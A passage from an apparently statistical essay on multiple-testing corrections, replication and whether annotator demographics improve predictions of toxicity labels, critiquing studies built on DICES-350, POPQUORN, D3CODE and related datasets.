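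The same paper warns that the bound can be too high if the analyst chooses the set after seeing the results. If the analyst kept only the six of the eight p-values that were below 0.05 and applied the method as though no others had been tested, the method would indicate that all six differences are real. The correct bound for those six, once the selection is accounted for, is still two.

### Recounting the results for DICES-350

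The full results for DICES-350 contain 32 significant values, six of which remain significant after correction. These counts come from the asterisks in the appendix of Prabhakaran and colleagues' paper.

| Measure | Tests | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRR | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| xRR | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| GAI | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| These three together | 60 | 17 | 2 |
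| Negentropy | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Cross-negentropy | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Plurality size | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Plurality agreement | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| All seven | 140 | 32 | 6 |

On the first three measures, only the xRR of Latine women and the GAI of white men remain significant after correction. The results on these measures for Asian women, white women, Black women, all Latine annotators and all white annotators are significant only before correction. The main text discusses these groups at length, so a reader could easily conclude that seven groups are notable instead of two.

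Of the six results in the full table that survive correction, four are for white men and one is for white annotators as a whole. White men score high on negentropy, cross-negentropy and plurality size, and all three results may largely reflect the same preference for answering "safe". The GAI result is more informative because it accounts for how often people choose each answer, but it covers only nine people.

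Prabhakaran and colleagues don't say which tests they corrected together. The two surviving p-values can be no larger than 0.0017 if they treated the 60 tests as one family, 0.0021 if they corrected all 140 tests together, and 0.0025 if they corrected each measure separately. If their program failed to double the p-values, as the published formula suggests, the two results survive the correction only if the original p-values were below half the applicable limit.

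### Shrinking estimates instead of widening intervals

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose using multilevel models instead of classical corrections. The partial pooling in these models moves the estimates themselves, while a classical correction only widens their intervals.

Suppose one of eight groups differs from the average by 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.16.

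| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| Bonferroni for eight groups | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Pooling, if true group differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Pooling, if they have a standard deviation of 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.59 |

A Bonferroni correction makes the result statistically insignificant but leaves the estimated gap at 0.84 points. Partial pooling adjusts that estimate by an amount that depends on how much the groups vary, which the model estimates from all eight. Gelman and colleagues point out that the gain in precision is largest when groups vary little, which is also when multiple comparisons cause the most trouble.

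Ordinary pooling shrinks all equally noisy estimates by the same proportion. When an analyst screens hundreds of possible effects and expects most to be close to zero, it would be better to shrink the small ones heavily and leave the large ones almost alone. Maurer and colleagues used a prior designed for this, called the horseshoe. In its basic form, each effect $\beta_j$ has the prior

$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\ \lambda_j^2\tau^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0, 1)$$

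All effects share $\tau$, which is small when most of them are close to zero and then shrinks them all towards zero. Each effect also has its own $\lambda_j$, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution. This distribution occasionally produces very large values, so an effect with strong support in the data can avoid the shrinkage.

Their models contained up to 5,264 effects, and they retained an effect if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. In POPQUORN, they retained seven: five features of the comments' language and two interactions between such features and the annotators' age or gender. Without shrinkage, ordinary 90% intervals in the largest model would exclude zero for about 526 effects even if none were real. They first selected language features using correlations between the features, without using the labels, so this step added no uncounted tests.

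The seven surviving effects have no guaranteed false discovery rate, because their reliability depends on whether the prior suits the data. The results also depend on which effects share a prior, much as a multiple-testing correction depends on which tests form a family. All effects here share one $\tau$, so adding hundreds of irrelevant language features can shrink $\tau$ and pull the estimate of a real race gap toward zero. An analyst mainly interested in race could give the demographic effects their own prior. No prior can correct for biased data, as the interaction between Hindu annotators and unusual tokens showed in Measuring Hate Speech.

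### A model that must pass in every group

A study that looks for a significant difference in any group needs a correction because each additional test is another chance of a false positive. *AltRA-Test* instead requires a language model to pass in all 13 DICES-350 groups, so adding groups makes it harder to pass overall.

To test a model within a group, the procedure resamples the conversations, draws three of the group's labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The model passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. A model that is unsuitable for one group should pass in that group at most about 5% of the time, so it can't pass in all 13 groups more often than that, and no correction for the number of groups is necessary.

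Good models often fail when they must pass every test. In the paper's basic simulations, models better than the human annotators passed a test 98% of the time with 200 items and 88% with 100. If the 13 tests were independent, such a model would pass all of them 77% of the time with 200 items and 19% with 100. The DICES-350 groups overlap, so the real chances are higher, but they still fall as the number of groups grows, as the paper acknowledges. *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (2025) found that requiring success on both of a trial's outcomes usually gave more power than a Bonferroni correction, but passing 13 tests is much harder than passing two.

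Also, a failure shows only that the data didn't rule out the null hypothesis, which is that the model is too much worse than a human. In every failure that *AltRA-Test* reports for its three otherwise successful models, the decision statistic was only slightly below zero, so the loss of agreement was acceptable in nearly 95% of the resamples. Results this close to the threshold are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the test exposed a "misalignment" with Latine annotators.

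The comparison was also hardest for Latine annotators. They had the highest agreement of the 13 groups (0.25), so the permitted fall in alpha was only 0.075, compared with 0.086 for white annotators, whose agreement was 0.14. The test used all 123 recruits, including the 19 whom the dataset's creators had judged unreliable, none of whom were Latine. The models may have failed because they had to match a more consistent set of people, even if they captured Latine annotators' views as well as anyone else's. Eight of the 13 groups had agreement below 0.2, the minimum that the paper recommends for using the test.

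This test doesn't automatically become harder to pass for small groups, because each panel has three people whether the group has 75 members or seven, and the bootstrap resamples conversations but not annotators. The smallest education group has seven members, so a pass there applies only to those seven people, and the 5% limit doesn't account for how a different seven would have judged. Resampling annotators as well would show this uncertainty, and more models would probably fail in the small groups.

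The rule for prompts, by contrast, makes passing easier, because each model used the best of four or five prompting techniques. With four independent attempts, a model just bad enough that it should fail would pass at least once about 19% of the time. A correction is therefore needed when a model can pass with any prompt, unless researchers choose the prompt on separate data, but not when it must pass in every group.

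### Preregistration and complete reporting

Researchers can avoid much of this by deciding which comparisons matter before they see the labels. A useful preregistration specifies the groups and how to merge small ones, the outcome and any cut-off, the rules for excluding annotators, the statistical model, and the tests that form one family. It should also separate a few main hypotheses from the exploratory ones. Researchers with three main hypotheses can apply a Holm correction to those three tests and still explore 100 other comparisons, as long as they report those as exploratory.

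A preregistration can't prove that the analyst hadn't already looked at the labels in a public dataset, so reporting every comparison, including those left out of the main analysis, is especially important. Each comparison needs an estimate, an interval, the group's size and an exact p-value. If a paper marks significance only with asterisks, readers can't correct for the family of comparisons they consider relevant.

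Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many combinations of attributes they explored, to reduce the risk of searching until something was significant. They also published the insignificant results in an appendix, which made the recount possible, but their main table shows only combinations with a significant GAI. In the text on D3, they describe Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 as having the highest IRR (0.177) and xRR (0.126). The appendix gives higher values for people over 50 from the region the paper calls Arab Culture, with an IRR of 0.190 and an xRR of 0.179. That xRR remains significant after correction, but the main table omits the group because its GAI of 1.06 is not significant.

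## Repeating the analysis on new annotators, new items and held-out predictions

Even a corrected and fully reported result comes from one set of annotators and one set of texts. To test whether it holds for others, researchers need labels that were not used in the first analysis. The claim determines whether those labels must come from new annotators, new texts or both.

| What is new | Claim it tests | What can still go wrong |
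|---|---|---|
| Annotators, with the same items | the groups differ on these items, whoever is recruited | the items may be unusual |
| Annotators and items | the groups differ on this kind of text | both samples may share a recruitment site or a badly worded question |
| Annotators whose labels a model has to predict | demographics help to predict a stranger's labels | the model may use the information badly |

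To check whether a group difference holds for new annotators, the analyst has to split the data by person, not just by item. Suppose annotators A to E from the first example label 300 comments in their usual pattern, and the analyst compares the first 150 comments with the last 150. The women's average is 0.67 points higher in both halves, but only because the same three women and two men labelled both.

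### Two halves of the D3CODE annotators

Maurer and colleagues did this with D3CODE. They randomly split its annotators into two halves of about 2,150 people each, with similar characteristics and ratings of the same comments, and fitted the same model to each half. Roughly half of the surviving effects, judged by 90% credible intervals as before, appeared in both models. The only annotator characteristic that survived on its own in both was the moral-foundation score for care, or concern for vulnerable people. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between an annotator characteristic and certain kinds of words. One of these, a different response to abusive words among Egyptian annotators, survived only in the first half.

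Maurer and colleagues interpret the effects that failed to recur as a sign of variation within groups, but the precision lost by halving the data could produce the same pattern. With half as many people, standard errors grow by about 41%, so an effect with an 80% chance of surviving in the full data has only about a 54% chance in each half. Suppose every effect were real, equally strong in both halves, and had a two-thirds chance of surviving in each. Then 44% of the effects would survive in both halves and another 44% in only one, so half of those that survived anywhere would recur.

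Comparing the estimates themselves is better than counting which ones stay significant. In this made-up example, a gap is significant in one half of the data but not in the other.

| | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| Second half | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.39 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
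| Both halves together | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.39 |

The halves don't differ significantly and the combined data support a gap, even though the second half alone looks like a failed replication. For a comparison chosen in advance, splitting the data only reduces precision. Splitting is useful when the analyst searches through many effects, because they can search one half freely, pick, say, seven effects, and test those in the other half, correcting for seven tests instead of thousands.

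### Three subsets of the Kumar data

CTDP, the data from Kumar and colleagues, allows a stricter check because different batches contain different comments and mostly different people. Maurer and colleagues drew three subsets of 300 batches each, together about 16% of the data. The only annotator characteristics that survived on their own in all three subsets were the opinions about seeing the comment and about removing it, which nearly restate the toxicity rating. Six interactions between annotator characteristics survived in at least two subsets. The paper describes four of them. Three involve one of these two opinions, and the fourth is between having been a target of toxic comments and views on whether technology benefits society.

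The absence of gender, age and race from this list is weak evidence against them. Maurer and colleagues used subsets because their models had reached the software's limits, and they warn that smaller samples make the estimates less certain, so the subsets may not support effects that the full data would have. Each subset contains about 5% of the data, which makes standard errors about 4.3 times as large as in the full dataset. Even without the shrinkage from the horseshoe prior, an effect would have to lie about 11 standard errors from zero in the full data to have an 80% chance of being supported in one subset.

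### Significance, variance explained and predictive gain

A gap that recurs in every sample may still be of little use for predicting any one person's label. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each label one comment, and 45% of the women and 35% of the men call it toxic. The second column shows the same percentages in a study a tenth of the size.

| | 1,000 people per group | 100 people per group |
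|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| p-value | below 0.00001 | 0.15 |
| Variance explained by gender | 1% | 1% |
| Correct guesses without gender | 60% | 60% |
| Correct guesses with gender | 60% | 60% |

Only the p-value depends on the number of people. The variance explained is the variance between the two groups' averages divided by the variance of all the labels:

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.40 \times 0.60} \approx 0.01$$

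Gender doesn't improve the guesses, because "not toxic" is the better guess for both women and men. If the shares were 55% and 45%, the gap and the variance explained would be the same, but knowing gender would raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to 55%. Knowing gender therefore improves accuracy only when one group's share is above 50% and the other's is below.

The area under the curve (AUC) avoids that problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "toxic" label than to a randomly chosen "not toxic" one, counting ties as half. For this comment, the AUC is 0.50 without gender and 0.55 with gender.

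*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real data to estimate how much of the variation among labels for the same item each demographic attribute explains. No single attribute explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, though several attributes together could explain more. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

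Wang and colleagues corrected their estimates for chance, which is essential when items have few labels. If nine people from four groups label an item, group membership explains about 38% of the variance in its labels on average, even when the groups don't really differ.

### The ecological fallacy and random groups

In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson described the ecological fallacy, the error of judging individuals by group averages. He found that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Orlikowski and colleagues give an example from toxicity labels: white annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every white annotator.

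Their 2023 experiment tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups improves predictions of their individual labels. It used 111,780 labels from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators and counted ratings of 2 to 4 as toxic. The baseline model is a language model shared by everyone, with a separate final layer for each annotator trained on that person's labels. A second version inserts a layer shared by everyone in a group, such as all women. A third version keeps these extra layers but assigns annotators to groups at random, in roughly the same proportions.

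The table shows some of the results as macro F1 scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the two labels and then averages the two scores, so a model can't do well by always guessing "toxic".

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.23 (0.53) | 62.25 (1.19) | 62.41 (0.92) |
| Men | 68.00 (0.49) | 67.66 (0.46) | 67.63 (0.53) |
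| Non-binary people | 56.33 (6.00) | 56.80 (7.24) | 58.00 (7.49) |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 (1.58) | 60.44 (1.05) | 60.52 (1.37) |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.50 (0.59) | 64.94 (1.33) | 65.24 (0.89) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The random groups matter because extra layers can change a model's performance whatever the groups mean. In the row for people aged 18 to 24, for example, information about age seems to add about one point to the baseline, but random groups add just as much. The random groups need to match the real ones in size because a layer shared by 2,450 women is trained on far more labels than one shared by 23 non-binary people. The scores for those 23 vary so much that the experiment could have missed a gain of several points.

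Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) object in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that the design gave demographics little chance to help. The annotators had about 22 labels each on average, too few to train a good personal layer. Group information ought to be most useful when personal data are scarce, but here every prediction still passed through the poorly trained personal layer. The objection is reasonable, and the experiment shows only that adding group information to this particular model of individuals brought no detectable gain. The same annotators also appeared in training and testing, so the experiment did not test whether demographics help predict the labels of new annotators.

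### When the model has already met the annotators

Testing a model on annotators who were in its training data usually makes demographics look more useful than they are. POPQUORN has 262 annotators, and the categories that Wang and colleagues use for gender, race, age and education allow 900 possible profiles, so many annotators probably have a profile that nobody else shares. Suppose the only Hispanic man in his early sixties with a doctorate calls nearly everything offensive. A model trained on his labels can learn to predict "offensive" for his profile. It will then predict his labels for new comments well, which makes his demographics look informative when the model has only learned how one man labels.

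The temptation is strong because individuals differ much more than groups. By the earlier estimate, lasting differences between people account for about 24% of the variation among POPQUORN ratings of the same comment, roughly nine times the share for the demographic attribute that explains the most.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on 147,297 labels from five datasets, including DICES-350 and the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

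When the test used new texts but familiar annotators, demographics improved the predictions, but annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the test annotators were new, demographics improved the predictions only negligibly in all five datasets. Among familiar annotators, demographics helped most for people with a unique demographic profile and did not consistently help for those with the most common profiles.

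Another possible explanation for that last comparison is that people with common profiles resemble the average annotator, whom the text-only model already predicts fairly well. The results for new annotators don't have this problem, but their 95% intervals come from 30 training runs and show how much the scores vary between runs, not how much they would vary with different test annotators. DICES-350 has only 104 people to divide among training, validation and testing.

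When a model is tested on annotators it was trained on, a control with shuffled profiles is useful only if each person keeps the same shuffled profile throughout. A wrong but unique profile identifies someone just as well as the right one, so any remaining advantage of the real profiles comes from their demographic information. If the analyst shuffles the profiles separately for every label, only the real profiles identify people, and they will give better predictions even if demographics are irrelevant.

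### Positive results from 2026

Zhang and Çöltekin report that demographics help considerably in predicting annotators' labels. Their method learns a representation of each annotator's profile that places people who give the same labels close together. On data from Kumar and colleagues, a model with a separate output for each annotator had an F1 of 0.543 for the "toxic" label, while their method had 0.645, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.008 over six runs. On data from Measuring Hate Speech, the corresponding F1 scores for the "hate speech" label were 0.608 and 0.725.

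However, they split the data by text, so most annotators in the test set were also in the training set. Of 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data, 2,315 appear in the training set and 2,263 in the test set. For the toxicity data, the published totals imply that at least two-thirds of the test annotators were also in the training set. The profiles combine many attributes, from education to political ideology, and there was no control with shuffled profiles.

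The size of the gain also depends on how the model represents text. Zhang and Çöltekin's simplest model uses only the text and learns from majority votes. On hate speech, it scores 0.415 with their preferred text encoder and 0.702 with another encoder, RoBERTa. The full demographic method scores 0.710 with RoBERTa, so its gain over the simplest model falls from 0.31 to 0.008, which is less than the standard deviation of either RoBERTa score. On the toxicity data, the gain with RoBERTa is 0.032. That gain may not come entirely from demographics, because the demographic model also learned from individual labels instead of majority votes.

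They rank attributes by how often neighbours in the learned representation share them, compared with chance. Education ranks first for hate speech, at 2.6 times the chance level, against 1.6 for gender. But the representation is calculated from these same attributes, so people who share many of them would tend to be neighbours even before training. The ratio also has a different maximum for each attribute. Two random annotators have the same gender about half the time, so the ratio for gender can't exceed 2, while the ratio for education can reach about 4.

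Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested several models on two datasets. In Measuring Hate Speech, both the comments and the annotators in the test set were new. In POPQUORN, only the comments were new, because holding out annotators as well would have left too few labels. The table gives AUC as a percentage, without and with demographics. The method in the first two rows starts from a text-only prediction and lets demographics change it mainly when the text-only model is uncertain. The last two models receive the demographic profile as part of the text.

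| Model | Measuring Hate Speech, new annotators | POPQUORN, familiar annotators |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 87.07 to 87.39 | 71.55 to 75.71 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | 86.86 to 87.02 | 71.68 to 73.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 85.50 to 86.10 | 61.44 to 68.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.05 to 87.54 | 66.18 to 68.61 |

The gains are between 0.2 and 0.6 points for new annotators and between 2 and 7.5 points for familiar ones. They have no uncertainty intervals, so the smallest could be training noise. But ToxDect-RoBERTa did slightly worse on both datasets when it received demographics as extra input without the selective adjustment. For language models that had no training on the task, adding demographics to the prompt lowered AUC in five of six comparisons.

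Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains in POPQUORN to its few training comments and many disputed ones, which leave a text-only model more room for improvement. It is at least as plausible that the gains came from testing on annotators already seen in training, since the 2025 experiment found almost no gain on the same offensiveness ratings when the annotators were new. Both factors may contribute.

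To examine when demographics help, they also split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset at random 1,400 times, always testing on comments and annotators that were not in the training set. Demographics improved predictions more when annotators disagreed little about the training comments and a lot about the test comments. With three possible labels, the gain correlated at −0.32 with disagreement in the training set and at 0.26 with disagreement in the test set. They show four combinations of split and model in detail. In the most favourable one, real profiles raised AUC from 64.73 to 66.01, while shuffled profiles lowered it to 64.54.

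This is the best evidence here that demographics can help predict labels from annotators the model hasn't seen, though a gain of 1.3 points on a favourable split is modest. The significance tests for the correlations are less convincing because all 1,400 splits reuse the same people and comments, so they are far from 1,400 independent observations.

### Predicting a group instead of a person

Demographics could be more useful for predicting how a whole group will respond. In the example with 2,000 people, a model without gender predicts that 40% of women will call the comment toxic, while a model with gender predicts 45%. For individual labels, knowing gender reduces the average squared error by only about 1%, from 0.24 to 0.2375. For the share of "toxic" labels among another 1,000 women, it reduces the expected squared error by about 91%. Wang and colleagues explain why. If $\bar y$ is the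 average label of $n$ people, $\bar p$ its expected value and $\hat y$ the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-\bar y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-\bar p)^2\bigr] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual labels that demographics can't explain. This noise dominates the error for one person and nearly disappears for 1,000, provided that people's deviations are independent.

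Wang and colleagues tested the idea on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, using nine language models that they only prompted and four that they trained. One version of each model received only the text, another also received the annotator's profile, and a third reasoned about the profile before answering. The table averages the results over models and datasets.

| Target and measure | Models | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
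|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, F1 (higher is better) | prompted | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| | trained | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Groups' shares, squared error (lower is better) | prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| | trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Everyone's share, squared error (lower is better) | prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| | trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

For individual labels, only the prompted models with reasoning improved significantly, and by just 0.016. Errors for groups and for all annotators together fell significantly with both kinds of profile model.

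But the comparison favours the models with profiles. A text-only model gives one yes/no answer per item, so its estimate of the share of people who find the item offensive is either 0% or 100%. A model with profiles answers once for each annotator, and its answers can average to something in between. Suppose 40% of people find a comment offensive. A text-only model that answers "no" has a squared error of 0.16. If varying the profile makes a model answer "yes" 30% of the time, its squared error is 0.01, even if it answers "yes" for the wrong people. Wang and colleagues could have detected this by shuffling the profiles, but they didn't include that control.

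Their other results suggest that much of the gain comes from this source. Each model also estimated directly what share of people would find the item offensive. On this task, the prompted text-only models had an average squared error of 0.065, compared with 0.191 from their yes/no answers and 0.128 from averaging the answers of the best version with profiles. When each estimate is scored separately, profiles with reasoning reduce the error only from 0.067 to 0.059 for prompted models and from 0.050 to 0.047 for trained ones, and neither change is marked as significant. BERT, an older and much smaller model trained on individual labels without demographics, had an error of 0.029 per item, and two versions with demographics had errors of 0.028 and 0.030.

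The large improvements in the table therefore can't be credited to demographic knowledge, although the argument about noise is still correct. The significance tests treat each combination of model and dataset as an observation, but there are only three datasets, and the D3CODE test set has 77 items. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the test annotators appeared in the trained models' training data.

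### A fairer test on new people

A convincing test would hold out both people and items, compare real profiles with shuffled ones and with a text-only model trained on individual labels, and have every model predict probabilities. Cai and Zafarani took pairs of annotators who gave the same comment opposite labels and checked whether the model gave the higher probability to the person who had called it hateful or offensive. This measure suits the test because both people read the same text, so the comment's severity can't affect the result. Real profiles did better than shuffled ones.

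Such a test needs many new people. In the example where 45% of women and 35% of men call a comment toxic, ranking these pairs by gender is correct about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Distinguishing that from 50% with 80% power takes about 360 independent pairs, or 720 people if each belongs to only one pair. Annotators who label many comments can belong to more pairs, but those pairs aren't independent, so the interval should come from resampling people.
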